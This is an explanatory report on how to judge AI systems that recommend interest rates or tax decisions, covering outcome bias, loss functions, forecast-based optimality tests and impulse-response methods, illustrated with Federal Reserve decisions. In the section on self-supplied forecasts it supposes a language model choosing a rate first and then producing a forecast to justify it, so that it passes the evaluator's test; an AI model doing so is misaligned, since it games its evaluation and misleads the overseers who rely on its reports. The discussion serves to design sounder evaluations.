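# Judging an AI system's economic policy decisions without controlled experiments

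## Why good results do not prove good decisions

Governments and central banks use economic policy to try to steer prices, jobs and incomes. They set interest rates, levy taxes, and choose who receives a benefit or an audit. People have always made these decisions, and for the past several decades they have used statistical models to help. *Learned systems*, whose decisions come from training on data or simulated experience, now do a growing part of the supporting work. Examples include a neural network that forecasts inflation and a large language model that reads economic reports and recommends an interest rate.

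Showing that an AI system makes good economic policy decisions is harder than showing that it forecasts well. Evaluators can check a forecast of next month's inflation against the published figure a few weeks later. But an interest-rate decision is only one of many influences on the economy, and nobody can rerun that economy at a different rate to isolate the decision's effect. Most mistakes in judging these decisions come from the natural shortcut of looking at how things turned out.

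### What learned systems do in economic policy

Forecasting is the most settled use of AI in central banks. Most economics departments now add machine learning to their traditional models, according to a 2026 survey of 31 central banks reported in Central Banking's *Central banks complement traditional models with AI*. Respondents rated the effect of AI on their work at three out of five on average, almost 50% higher than in 2023 and 2024, according to Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report*. *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?* (Mustacchi, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank uses machine learning to forecast inflation and assess inflation risks in real time. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* lists "Economic Trend Modeling" as deployed in the division that prepares monetary policy. AI is less widely used outside economics departments. More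 than 60% of the central banks that answered a survey by the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum said that AI tools did not yet support their core operations, according to finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks*.

Tax authorities have gone further, because they have many small decisions to make. According to the OECD's *Tax administration then and now* (2025), the share of tax administrations that report using AI rose from 9% in 2016 to 69% in 2023, with another 24% introducing it. Use is clearly rising, though estimates of its level differ. The International Growth Centre, a research body that advises governments, found that 80% of the authorities it surveyed were using AI-based processes or close to it by the end of 2025, and it cites an OECD inventory that gives 48.5%. The OECD's *AI in Government* describes how these systems score taxpayers, flag anomalies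 and rank cases for review. Their output is close to being the decision, since a taxpayer with a low score may never be audited.

*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) simulates the committee that sets US interest rates. Several language-model agents read economic indicators and the Beige Book, the Fed's digest of reports from its regions, then debate and vote. The best version matched 93.75% of the committee's decisions in 2023 and 2024, or 15 of 16 scheduled meetings. The Fed left its rate unchanged at nine of those meetings, so a program that always predicted no change would have scored 56%. A similar simulation, *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025), covered 60 meetings between 2000 and 2025 and reached an F1 score of only 0.48, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. Both scores measure agreement with the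 Fed. If the Fed raised rates too late in some year, a system that copied it perfectly would also have been too late, but would still have received a perfect score.

No central bank or finance ministry is publicly known to have handed a macroeconomic decision to a machine learning system. Elvira Nabiullina, head of the Bank of Russia, said in April 2026 that her bank uses AI for primary data analysis but not to discuss or decide monetary policy (TASS, *Bank of Russia uses AI technologies for analysis*). Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, reportedly made a similar statement, but the source is weak, a news aggregator's summary (AllMind, *Fed's Cook says the central bank is using AI*), and the date of her remarks is unclear.

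The nearest case to delegation comes from Kazakhstan, although it involves the board of a wealth fund, which does not set interest rates or taxes. In October 2025 the state wealth fund Samruk-Kazyna gave SKAI, a system built on a Kazakh language model, a vote on its board of directors. *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (BAQ.KZ, 2026) reports that by early January 2026 SKAI had taken part in six meetings, each with three to seven agenda items, and that it and the other directors had voted for practically all of them. *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* (TASS) reports that the financial regulator then told an association of minority shareholders that only a natural person may sit on a company's board. SKAI's voting record is also weak evidence about its judgement, because it nearly always voted with the majority and so its votes changed hardly anything.

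Proposals for AI policymaking go well beyond current practice. In November 2026 the writer Sebastian Mallaby declared in the New York Times that "the time for an algorithmic Fed has come". Fitzgerald (2026) quotes this line with approval in *The Bots Are Coming for the Federal Reserve*. But Mustacchi points out that a system that shapes the forecasts, scenarios and risks a committee considers also shapes the committee's reasoning, whoever votes. The question of quality therefore already arises for systems that only advise.

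### Decisions, rules and competence

Suppose a central bank meets when inflation stands at 4%, two points above its target, and raises its interest rate by half a point. Behind the move lies a *policy rule*, or reaction function: the mapping from what the decision-maker observes to what it does. In its simplest form,

i = φπ + e

where i is the interest rate (measured from its normal level), π is the gap between inflation and its target, and φ is the strength of the response. The last term, e, is a *policy shock*, a change in the rate that the usual rule does not explain. A *shock* in general is an unexpected disturbance that is not a response to the state of the economy, such as a war that doubles the price of oil.

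A learned system's rule can rarely be written in one line. It consists of a network's trained weights and, for a language model, also the instructions in its prompt and some randomness in its answers, so the same inputs can yield different recommendations. An evaluator can test it on hypothetical situations more easily than a human committee's rule, because anyone with access to the system can enter such a situation and see what it recommends.

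To call an outcome good or bad, an evaluator needs a *loss function*, a stated score of bad outcomes in which lower is better. A common form is

L = (inflation gap)² + λ × (unemployment gap)²

where λ is the weight on unemployment relative to inflation. Because of the squares, one miss of four points counts as much as sixteen misses of one point. Two more terms complete the basic vocabulary. A *counterfactual* is what would have happened under a different decision or rule. An *episode* is one stretch of history that tests a policy, such as a recession or a banking panic.

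An evaluation may judge a single decision (such as a half-point rise in interest rates), the rule that produced it, or the system's general competence. Evidence about one of these may be of little use in judging another. Judging a single decision means comparing it with the other options available that day. Judging the rule means considering every situation in which it is likely to be used, including those that have not come up. Raising rates at every meeting is a bad rule, even though a system that recommends it will look shrewd in a year of surging inflation and its decisions that year may even be right.

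A competent system would also decide well in economies that work differently from the one in its training data. In remarks reported by Gazeta.Ru, Nabiullina argued that AI is of limited use for rate decisions when the structure of the economy is changing, because it learns from old data. A system may follow an excellent rule for the old economy, but a long run of success there would not show how well it will do in the new one.

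### Inherited conditions, shocks and structure

The simplest way to grade a central banker is to average inflation and unemployment over their term. In *Evaluating Policy Institutions*, Barnichon and Mesters (2024) call this approach naive and name three confounders, which affect the result but are outside the policy-maker's control: inherited conditions, shocks to the economy, and its structure.

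Results over a short term in office can depend mostly on inherited conditions. For example, two systems might follow the same rule, under which the gap between inflation and its target halves every year. One takes over with inflation at 8% against a target of 2%. Its gaps in four successive years are 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 percentage points, and its average squared gap is about 12. The other takes over with inflation on target and meets no shocks, so its average squared gap is zero. Ranking the systems by results would place the second far ahead of the first, even though they follow the same rule.

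Shocks can also make one policy-maker's results worse than another's, even when both start from the same conditions. Barnichon and Mesters find that losses under the young Federal Reserve in the 1920s and 1930s were much larger than those under the earlier, passive gold standard. Yet they estimate that the early Fed performed no worse than the gold standard relative to what was achievable. The gold standard was a weak benchmark, though, and they judge the Fed's reaction in the Great Depression to have been highly sub-optimal.

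Easterly, Kremer and colleagues found in *Good Policy or Good Luck?* that a country's growth rate in one decade correlates only weakly with its growth in another, at 0.1 to 0.3, while traits such as education and political stability correlate across decades at 0.6 to 0.9. If those stable traits drove growth, the countries that grew fast in one decade should mostly have grown fast in the next. Shocks, above all to the prices of a country's exports relative to its imports, account for a large part of the differences in growth, so a government's one good decade was often the result of luck.

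The structure of the economy is the least visible of the three, and Barnichon and Mesters illustrate it with two imaginary policy-makers, Red and Blue. Both follow the same rule, raising the interest rate by 1.5 points for every point of excess inflation. Both face cost-push shocks, which drive prices up directly. They differ only in the slope of the Phillips curve, κ, which measures how much inflation falls for a given slowdown in output. κ is 0.5 in Red's economy and 0.2 in Blue's.

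In their model a cost-push shock of size one moves inflation by 1/(1 + κφ/σ) and output by −(φ/σ)/(1 + κφ/σ), where σ governs how weakly spending reacts to interest rates. They set σ at 6. The loss is the sum of the two squared effects, with output standing in for employment. Working through their formula gives these figures:

| Policy-maker | Slope κ | Loss under the rule φ = 1.5 | Lowest attainable loss | Shortfall |
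|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.840 | 0.800 (at φ = 3) | 0.040 |
| Blue | 0.2 | 0.964 | 0.962 (at φ = 1.2) | 0.002 |

Red's results are clearly better than Blue's. But Red's economy is easy to manage, and a firmer response would have made it much more stable, while Blue did almost as well as anyone could have. Blue therefore ranks above Red in the last column, which shows what Barnichon and Mesters call the distance to minimum loss. Filling in that column requires knowledge of both economies, which an evaluator of real policy lacks.

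A ministry that gave a learned system a two-year trial would face all three confounders at once. The system would start at some stage of the business cycle, face whatever shocks occurred during those two years, and operate in an economy whose slopes nobody knows precisely.

### One trial of each

Even if two policies started from the same conditions in the same economy, chance would make their results an unreliable guide to which was better. Suppose decision X turns out well 70% of the time and decision Y 50% of the time, and each gets one independent trial. An observer who ranks them by their results gets the order right if X succeeds and Y fails, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. The observer gets it backwards if Y succeeds and X fails, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. In the remaining 50% of cases, both succeed or both fail, so the results don't show which is better.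 A gap of twenty percentage points is large, and rival interest-rate decisions may differ by much less.

A single result is some evidence of how good a decision was, but weak evidence. An evaluator might start out thinking that a system's decision was equally likely to have had a 70% or a 50% chance of success. After a success, the probability that it had the 70% chance rises from 50% to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5), or about 58%. After a failure, that probability falls to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5%.

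Real policy gives the observer less information than this. The central bank carries out X or Y but never both, so someone has to estimate what would have happened under the other decision. The 15% of wrong rankings arises because the trials are independent, so X can have bad luck while Y has good luck. If both decisions could face the same luck, so that X succeeded in every circumstance where Y would, X would come out ahead 20% of the time, the two would tie 80% of the time, and Y would never rank above X. This is a large part of the appeal of replaying one stretch of history under two different rules.

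### Outcome bias

People give single results too much weight when they judge decisions. The classic demonstration is a set of five experiments in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988). Outcomes can be legitimate evidence about a decision. If a surgeon's patient dies, the surgeon may have ignored a warning sign that the person judging the decision never heard about. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey told their subjects everything the decision-maker knew, including the probabilities, and varied only the outcome. Any difference in the ratings then had to come from the outcome itself.

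In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of those who have it. The decision's average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, decisions that turned out well scored 0.70 points higher, even though every subject saw both versions and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer. Seven of the last eight subjects said afterwards that outcomes should not count, but those seven also showed the bias.

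Subjects who read a medical story may suspect that the doctor knew more than the text says. The third experiment avoided this problem by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, and subjects rated his choice from −30 to 30. When he gambled, his choice scored 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Ratings also depended on the result of a gamble he had declined. When he took the $200, his choice scored 9.3 if he then learned that the gamble would have paid and 15.1 if he learned that it would have failed. An official who holds interest rates steady could be judged the same way if other countries cut theirs and prosper.

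In the remaining experiments, outcomes also affected how subjects judged the decision-maker. In the fourth, 29 subjects also predicted how competent the physician would be in future, and they rated physicians with lucky patients 3.4 points higher on a scale of 0 to 100. The effect was small, but it appeared even though Baron and Hershey had excluded everyone who thought that outcomes were relevant to competence.

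The fifth experiment, with 111 students, is more telling because the worse decision led, by luck, to the better outcome. Another student picks between an ordinary deck of cards, half red and half black, and a mystery deck of unknown make-up. A red card wins $20 for both players. In one version, the student draws first from the mystery deck and then switches to the ordinary one. Switching is sensible after a black card, since the mystery deck now looks worse, but it is a mistake after a red card. Yet of 29 subjects who saw the student win both times, and so switch after a red card, 13 became more willing to let that student choose for them and only 1 became less willing. Of 29 who saw the student lose both times, and so switch after a black card, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

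The early samples were small. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) later repeated the first experiment with 692 people recruited online (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*). They registered their analysis in advance and showed each participant only one ending. The ending shifted ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, the effect was still 0.64, though with a wide margin of error (0.21 to 1.08). So telling a review panel to ignore results is unlikely to be enough.

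None of these subjects was judging an economic authority or a machine, so the size of the effect in such a setting is a guess. Baron and Hershey also say that outcomes deserve weight when the decision-maker had information that the judge lacks, when there is little else to go on, or when a series of similar decisions allows people to revise the probabilities. The first condition often holds for a human committee, whose members may know more than the minutes record, but it applies less to a learned system whose operators have logged every input.

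### The choice of loss function

Suppose that an evaluator had dealt with luck, inheritance and structure, and knew exactly what two systems would achieve on average. The ranking could still go either way. Let system A keep inflation within 1 point of its target but leave unemployment 2 points off, while system B misses both by 1.5 points. The loss function given earlier then yields:

| System | Inflation gap | Unemployment gap | Loss with λ = 1 | Loss with λ = 0.25 |
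|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.50 | 2.81 |

System B is better with equal weights, but A is better, and by a wider margin, with a quarter of the weight on unemployment. The ranking reverses at a λ of about 0.71. Economic data cannot show which side of that value is correct, because λ represents how much inflation a society will accept to avoid unemployment.

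The best rule also depends on the weight placed on output. In the model of Red and Blue, doubling that weight halves the ideal response to inflation. In Red's economy it falls from 3 to 1.5, which is the rule Red was already following. Red, who reacted too weakly under equal weights, now makes no error, and Blue, whose rule was nearly ideal, now reacts too strongly.

Barnichon and Mesters therefore state their verdicts on the Fed for a loss function with equal weights on inflation and unemployment. The Fed's legal mandate names both goals but gives no numbers. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. The designers of such a system have to put the weights into the reward, so the weights are written down. If they train the system with λ at 0.25 and an auditor grades it with λ at 1, it will look incompetent even if it does what they built it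 to do. A language model that recommends interest rates usually comes with no stated weights, so the evaluator has to choose them, preferably before seeing the results.

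## Judging a single decision by what was known at the time

An evaluator who has settled on a loss function can judge a decision before seeing its results. For example, a central bank that sets its interest rate in March has a forecast of inflation and unemployment for the years ahead, and some idea of how a higher or lower rate would change both. If another rate would have improved the forecast according to the loss function, the decision was a mistake when it was made, even if the economy later does well. Otherwise it was sound, even if an oil shock leads to a bad outcome.

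Barnichon and Mesters (2023) turned this idea into a statistical test in *A Sufficient Statistics Approach for Macro Policy*. The test uses forecasts of the policy-maker's targets under the chosen policy and estimates of how much a change in policy would move those targets. An evaluator with both does not need a full model of the economy.

### The best adjustment

The test consists of one formula:

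d = −(R′WR)⁻¹ R′W E[Y]

- Y is a list of future gaps between the targets and their goals, such as the inflation gap and the unemployment gap in each quarter of the next five years.
- E[Y] is the forecast of that list, given the chosen policy and the information available on the day.
- R holds the effect of a one-unit change in policy on each entry in the list. The prime in R′ means that its rows and columns have changed places, so that the multiplication works.
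- W holds the weights from the loss function, including λ for the unemployment entries.
- d is the change in policy that would make the expected loss as small as possible. Barnichon and Mesters call it the optimal policy perturbation. If d is zero, no change of that kind would have helped.

With a single policy instrument, the formula reduces to a fraction. The numerator is the sum of the forecast gaps, each multiplied by the effect of policy on it and by its weight. The denominator is the sum of the squared effects, with the same weights. The fraction has a minus sign because policy should offset the gaps.

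Suppose that the forecast puts inflation 1 point above target and unemployment on target. A one-point rise in the interest rate lowers inflation by 0.5 and raises unemployment by 0.5, and the two goals count equally. The top of the fraction is (−0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0) = −0.5, and the bottom is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. So d is +1, and the bank should have set its rate a full point higher. Trying out other changes confirms it:

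| Extra rise in the rate | Inflation gap | Unemployment gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bank does best by removing only half of the excess inflation. The table also shows that missing the best rate by half a point adds only 0.125 to the loss, while missing it by a full point adds four times as much.

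An evaluator can find the shortfall of Red, the imaginary policy-maker, without the full knowledge of Red's economy that the earlier comparison with Blue required. It is enough to know that after the cost-push shock, inflation will be 0.889 points above target and output 0.222 below normal, and that an unexpected one-point tightening lowers inflation by 0.074 and output by 0.148. The formula then gives a d of 1.2. Adding 1.2 points to what Red's rule prescribes cuts the loss from 0.84 to 0.80, the lowest attainable. The evaluator can work this out without knowing the slope of the Phillips curve because, in an economy with linear relationships, a deliberate change in policy has the same effect as a surprise of the same size.

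Nobody knows R or E[Y] exactly, so Barnichon and Mesters draw many plausible values of both, calculate d for each draw, and report the average and a range. If the range excludes zero, they reject the claim that the decision was optimal. Uncertainty about R also makes the best adjustment smaller, because a larger adjustment magnifies any error in its estimated effects. In the example, if each effect of 0.5 had a standard error of 0.25, the best rise would shrink from 1 point to 0.8.

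### Verdicts on the Federal Reserve

*A Sufficient Statistics Approach for Macro Policy Evaluation* (Barnichon and Mesters, 2022), the working-paper version of the study, covers US interest-rate decisions from 1990 to 2018. It uses the forecasts of the Fed's own policy-makers and estimates the effects of policy from surprises in financial markets within a 30-minute window around each announcement. It tests adjustments to the current interest rate and to the slope of the expected path of rates, which the Fed can influence by making promises about future rates.

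The current rate was never exactly right, but on average the best adjustment was only 0.25 points up or down. Three decisions received a closer look:

| Decision | Adjustment tested | Best estimate (points) | 68% range | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1990 | Current rate | −0.11 | −0.3 to 0.2 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| April 2008 | Current rate | −0.37 | −0.6 to −0.1 | −0.9 to 0.1 |
| April 2010 | Slope of the expected path | −0.90 | −1.2 to −0.6 | −1.7 to −0.1 |

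In June 1990 the Fed faced both high inflation and excess unemployment. A central bank that cared only about inflation should have set its rate 0.7 percentage points higher, and one that cared only about unemployment should have set it 0.2 points lower. When the two goals are weighted equally, the reasons to raise the rate and to lower it almost cancel out, so the test gives no reason to fault the decision.

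In April 2008, five months before Lehman Brothers failed, the Fed cut its rate by a quarter point to 2% and left it there until October. Its own forecasts implied that it should have cut by another quarter or half point, because extra stimulus would have raised inflation only about two years later, after the surge in energy prices had passed. The evidence against the decision is moderate, since the 95% range for the estimated further cut includes zero, although the 68% range does not.

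By April 2010 the rate was at zero, so the Fed could not cut it further. Between 2009 and 2013 the rate was about 1 point above the test's recommended level, but Barnichon and Mesters do not count that as a mistake. They do fault the Fed for making too little use of promises about future rates, a finding that holds even at the 95% level.

Whoever runs such an audit has to choose a confidence level. Barnichon and Mesters suggest that a policy-maker who badly wants to avoid wrong decisions might act at 68% confidence. But that level produces false alarms. A system that made the best possible decision at all eight meetings in a year would still fail the test two or three times on average, because a 68% range misses the true value 32% of the time.

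A web appendix to the published article, *A Sufficient Statistics Approach for Macro Policy Evaluation* (Barnichon and Mesters, 2023), extends the analysis to 2022 and varies the weight on unemployment from 0.2 to 2. The findings about the current rate hold at every weight tried. The findings about the slope weaken when the weight is low, because the effects of policy on inflation are harder to estimate. For the pandemic, the appendix uses a "shadow" interest rate, a constructed measure that can fall below zero. The best adjustment in 2020 was about −0.5 points, but the uncertainty was so large that the test was inconclusive. The test is least useful in unprecedented episodes, when people would most like to know whether a system is deciding well.

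### Using only the information of the day

Statistical offices revise their figures, sometimes years later, and an evaluator who uses the revised figures can wrongly fault a sensible decision. Suppose the first data lead to the forecast in the worked example, with inflation 1 point too high, and the bank raises its rate by 1 point. The test gives a d of zero. A year later, revised data show that inflation had been on target. An evaluator who reran the test on the revised data would get a d of −1 and conclude that the bank should not have raised its rate. That conclusion would reflect the quality of the first data rather than of the decision, because the bank could not have acted on figures that did not yet exist.

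The same rule ought to apply to R, the estimated effects of policy, but it is harder to follow. Barnichon and Mesters say that evaluators should ideally leave out any observation from after the decision, but they accept that this may be impossible when a policy is new. Their strongest verdict is against the Fed's decision of April 2010, yet they used data from 2008 to 2018 to estimate the effect of changing the slope, so most of their evidence dates from after the decision. That month, the Fed could have known its own forecasts but not how well its new tool would work.

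Hindsight is useful for separating a bad forecast from a bad response to it. In March 2021 US unemployment was 6.2% and forecasters expected inflation to rise only modestly, but it surged. In the San Francisco Fed's *What If?* (2022), Barnichon calculated the best path for the interest rate after replacing the March 2021 forecast with what happened up to early 2022 and the Fed's June 2022 projections after that. He found that even with this foresight, the Fed should have raised its rate by only about 1 point immediately and to nearly 2% by early 2022. By mid-2022 inflation would have been about 1 point lower (95% range 0.2 to 2) and unemployment about 2 points higher (1 to 3).

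The recommended response is mild because policy was estimated to affect unemployment more than inflation. In data from 1990 to 2007, a policy shock big enough to lower inflation by 0.1 points after two years raised unemployment by 0.3 points. Given those effects and equal weights on inflation and unemployment, a central bank facing 1 point of excess inflation should remove only a tenth of it, which cuts the loss from 1 to 0.9. In the worked example, where policy affected inflation and unemployment equally, the loss fell by half. The verdict on the Fed would be harsher if policy had a stronger effect on inflation in 2021 than it did before 2007, and the San Francisco Fed letter warns that the older estimates may not apply to the pandemic.

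Orphanides (2023), in *Has the Fed Escaped the Forward Guidance Trap?*, judges the Fed more harshly, calling its 2021 policy an error because it kept its rate at zero while both actual and expected inflation were rising. His criticism covers all of 2021, whereas Barnichon's calculation starts from March. Leaving the rate alone could have been defensible in the spring but not by the autumn, because the Fed had different information at each decision.

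### A decision as part of a series

Testing each decision by itself can also be unfair to a bank that is keeping a promise. Hebden and Winkler, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, use the same two inputs, forecasts and estimated effects of policy, to calculate whole paths of interest rates. Their *Computation of Policy Counterfactuals in Sequence Space* (2024) takes the Fed's projections after the pandemic shock of 2020 and the policy effects implied by two models that the Fed has used for policy analysis. It finds that a bank able to bind itself would have done best to make a strong promise in 2020 to keep rates low, and to honour it even as inflation rose. Compared with a simple rule that raises rates when inflation rises, that bank would have appeared too slow to raise them.

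An auditor who tested such a bank's decisions late in the episode would probably fail them. By then the promise has already encouraged people to spend during the slump, and only the downside of keeping it remains. The plan that was best at the start is no longer best, which economists call time inconsistency. Barnichon and Mesters found that time inconsistency hardly affected their results for the Fed between 1990 and 2022, but they tested only two kinds of adjustment, whereas Hebden and Winkler chose the entire path. An evaluator of a learned system should therefore check whether it has made commitments, and judge the decision to make them along with the decision to keep them.

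The *Lucas critique*, named after the economist Robert Lucas, is a more basic objection to testing single decisions. It holds that relations estimated under one policy rule may change when the rule changes, because people adapt. Lucas concluded that economists could evaluate only rules. Kocherlakota (2018), in *Practical Policy Evaluation*, replies that officials rarely choose a rule. They usually face one decision in a long series of similar ones, such as whether to move the interest rate by a quarter point today. He uses game theory to argue that they can find the best choice by applying regression, a standard statistical technique, to past decisions and their results.

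Kocherlakota's argument requires that the public cannot see exactly what the policy-maker wants, and that the hidden part varies enough to explain any choice. People can then attribute even a surprising rate rise to an unusually hawkish mood, so it does not change what they expect of the policy-maker in future, and the old relation between decisions and results still holds. The hidden variation must also come from non-economic causes that affect the economy only through the decision. Past decisions then contain a series of natural experiments, in which the policy-maker did different things in similar circumstances. Kocherlakota gives economic theory a modest role, using it to fill in where such data are scarce.

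Both conditions are more plausible for a committee whose members change than for a learned system. If outsiders can query the system, they can find out what it would do in almost any situation, and an odd decision would suggest that someone had altered or overruled it. A system that always responds to the same inputs in the same way also produces no natural experiments. Handing decisions from a committee to a system is a change of rule, so Kocherlakota's argument does not cover the handover, though it might cover later decisions, once people had grown used to the system.

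The structure of the economy can depend on the policy rule. For example, people's expectations of inflation may be firmly fixed under one rule and drift under another. Barnichon and Mesters show that, in this case, a nonzero d in their test still proves that the decision was not optimal. But acting on d may no longer improve matters, because the adjustment could tip the economy from one state into the other, so the evaluator may be unable to say what the decision should have been.

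### When the system supplies its own forecasts

The test judged the Fed's decisions using the Fed's own forecasts. Judging a learned system by its own forecasts opens a large loophole. With the effects in the worked example, d equals the forecast inflation gap minus the forecast unemployment gap, so a system that leaves rates alone will pass whenever it forecasts that the two gaps will be equal. Suppose the forecast unemployment gap is zero and inflation is heading for 1 point above target. If the system forecasts that inflation will be on target, d is zero instead of +1. The poor forecast and the poor decision have the same cause, and the test detects neither.

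When the forecasts come from the system being judged, the test measures only whether the decision is consistent with them. A failure is still strong evidence against the decision, which was wrong even if the system's view of the economy was right. A pass is much weaker evidence in its favour, because the forecasts may be biased. A language model could also choose a rate first and then produce a forecast to justify it. Asking for the forecast in a separate run, before mentioning a decision, would make this harder but would not remove unintentional bias from the forecast.

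Evaluators can use past errors to partly correct for forecast bias. If a system's inflation forecasts have been 1 point too low on average, Barnichon and Mesters would add 1 point to the current forecast before calculating d. This requires a record of genuine forecasts, which a new system lacks, and it is difficult to determine how well language models forecast. If evaluators cannot estimate the bias but can put a limit on it, they can assume the bias most favorable to the system. Suppose the forecast puts inflation 1 point above target and could be wrong by at most half a point. In the example, d must then lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so the rate was too low for any bias within that limit.

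The better remedy is to use someone else's forecasts. Barnichon and Mesters name two polls of professional forecasters, the Survey of Professional Forecasters and Blue Chip, and describe how an evaluator can build forecasts from a large set of economic data. The central bank's staff forecasts are another option if the staff did not rely on the system. Einarsson (2024) applied the test to the Fed using a statistical model that updates its forecasts as new data arrive and ties its long-run forecasts to surveys. He could reject the Fed's policy as early as the start of February 2008, because the model's forecasts quickly reflected the worsening outlook for unemployment. An independent forecast can therefore reveal a mistake sooner than the decision-maker's own quarterly projections.

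Outside forecasts can mislead the evaluator because they include a guess about what the central bank will do. Suppose a system proposes to leave the interest rate unchanged while professional forecasters assume a one-point rise. In the worked example, they would forecast that inflation and unemployment will both be half a point too high. The formula then gives a d of zero, and the system passes because of a rise it never proposed. Before using the formula, the evaluator has to remove the effect of the assumed rise, which restores the original forecast and a d of +1. This is possible only if the forecasters state the interest rate they assumed or the evaluator can infer it.

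Independent forecasters can also make the same mistake. In March 2021 the median Fed policy-maker expected inflation of 2.4% for the year, and the Blue Chip forecast was 2.3%, according to the San Francisco Fed. An auditor who distrusted the Fed's forecast and used the Blue Chip one instead would have reached much the same verdict and missed the coming surge just as badly. A few economists warned at the time that supply bottlenecks and heavy government spending could push prices up. Repeating the test with their less favourable outlook would have shown how much the verdict depended on the consensus being right.

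## Separating the effect of policy from the effect of luck

The test of a single decision depends on forecasts, so it misses whatever the forecasters miss. An evaluator can judge the rule behind the decisions without forecasts by looking back over many shocks. Over a few decades, oil prices jump, banks fail and governments rearm, and the central bank responds each time. Luck determines which shocks arrive and how large they are. The central bank is responsible only for damage that a better response would have prevented. Barnichon and Mesters measure that damage in *Evaluating Policy Institutions*, the study that introduced Red and Blue.

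### Two responses and a regression

An *impulse response* is the difference between the path a variable follows after a shock and the path it would have followed without one. The method requires two kinds of impulse response. The first is the response of inflation and unemployment to a non-policy shock, such as a jump in oil prices, which already includes the effect of the central bank's usual reaction. The second is the response of the same variables to a policy shock, which measures what the bank could have achieved by doing more.

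In his comments on the study, the economist David Romer simplifies the idea to one shock, one instrument and one goal (Romer, 2024, *Discussion of "Evaluating Policy Institutions"*). Suppose an oil shock raises inflation by *a* under the existing rule, and each extra point on the interest rate lowers inflation by *b*. Adding *a/b* points to the usual response would cancel the effect of the shock. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3, the bank should have raised its rate by 2 points more than it did. If *a* is zero, the bank's response was right, however large the oil shocks were.

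With two goals and effects that last for years, no single adjustment can cancel everything. After an adjustment of τ, the effects of the shock change from Γ to Γ + Rτ, and the evaluator looks for the τ that makes the sum of their squares as small as possible. The answer is a regression of one impulse response on the other:

τ = −(R′R)⁻¹ R′Γ

- Γ lists the effects of a non-policy shock on the inflation and unemployment gaps, quarter by quarter, under the actual rule.
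- R lists the effects of a policy shock on the same gaps.
- τ is the best change in the bank's response to that shock. Barnichon and Mesters call it the optimal reaction adjustment. It is the bank's reaction error with the sign reversed, so a negative τ means that the bank set its rate too high.

This version gives the two goals equal weight. It has the same form as the formula for a single decision, with the average effect of a shock in place of the forecast. Putting the best τ back into the loss shows how much the bank could have saved:

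Δ = Γ′R (R′R)⁻¹ R′Γ

This is the *distance to minimum loss* for one kind of shock, or how far the result falls short of the best attainable one. Adding up Δ over all kinds of shock gives the total loss from responding badly. Policy shocks add a further R′R, because random moves in the interest rate disturb the economy and an ideal policy would have none.

Red and Blue both raise the interest rate by 1.5 points for each point of excess inflation, but Red's Phillips curve is steeper. For them, the calculation runs as follows:

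| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a cost-push shock on inflation | 0.889 | 0.952 |
| Effect of a cost-push shock on output | −0.222 | −0.238 |
| Effect of a one-point policy shock on inflation | −0.074 | −0.032 |
| Effect of a one-point policy shock on output | −0.148 | −0.159 |
| R′Γ | −0.0329 | 0.0076 |
| R′R | 0.0274 | 0.0262 |
| Best change in the response (τ) | +1.20 | −0.29 |
| Distance to minimum loss (Δ) | 0.040 | 0.002 |

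Red should have responded to each cost-push shock with 1.2 points more, and Blue with 0.29 points less. So Red has the worse policy despite its lower loss. The earlier comparison gave the same result, but it used the equations of the two economies. For this one, an evaluator could estimate the first four rows from data and calculate the rest.

The shortcut works under two conditions, which Wolf sets out in *Evaluating Policy Counterfactuals*. Households and firms must react only to the path of the interest rate they see and expect, not to the rule that produced it. The economy must also be roughly linear, so that a shock twice as large has twice the effect. The first condition is a limited answer to the Lucas critique, and it fails if people treat interest-rate moves as clues about the state of the economy.

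### Finding the shocks

Central banks usually change interest rates in response to something that also tends to affect the economy. If a bank cuts its rate because it sees a recession coming, and the recession arrives, a naive comparison would suggest that rate cuts cause recessions. To estimate R, researchers need rate changes that were not responses to the economic outlook. Barnichon and Mesters use a different source of such changes for each period of US history.

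For 1913 to 1941, Barnichon and Mesters rely on the written record. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz searched it for times when the money supply moved in ways that economic conditions did not explain, and Christina and David Romer later extended their list. The causes of these movements included the doctrines of the time and the beliefs of particular officials. For the decades after the Second World War, Barnichon and Mesters use a later series by the Romers, who took the Fed's intended rate changes and removed the part that its own forecasts could explain.

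From 1990, they measure policy shocks using federal funds futures, whose prices depend on where traders expect the Fed's interest rate to be, here up to three months ahead. Just before an announcement, the price reflects how traders expect the Fed to respond to all public news. If the price implies a rate of 2% before the announcement and 2.2% after it, the policy shock is 0.2 points, even if the Fed raised its rate by half a point. When the Fed knows something that traders do not, they may take a surprise rise as a sign that the economy is stronger than they thought. The measured shock then includes news about the economy as well as the change in policy.

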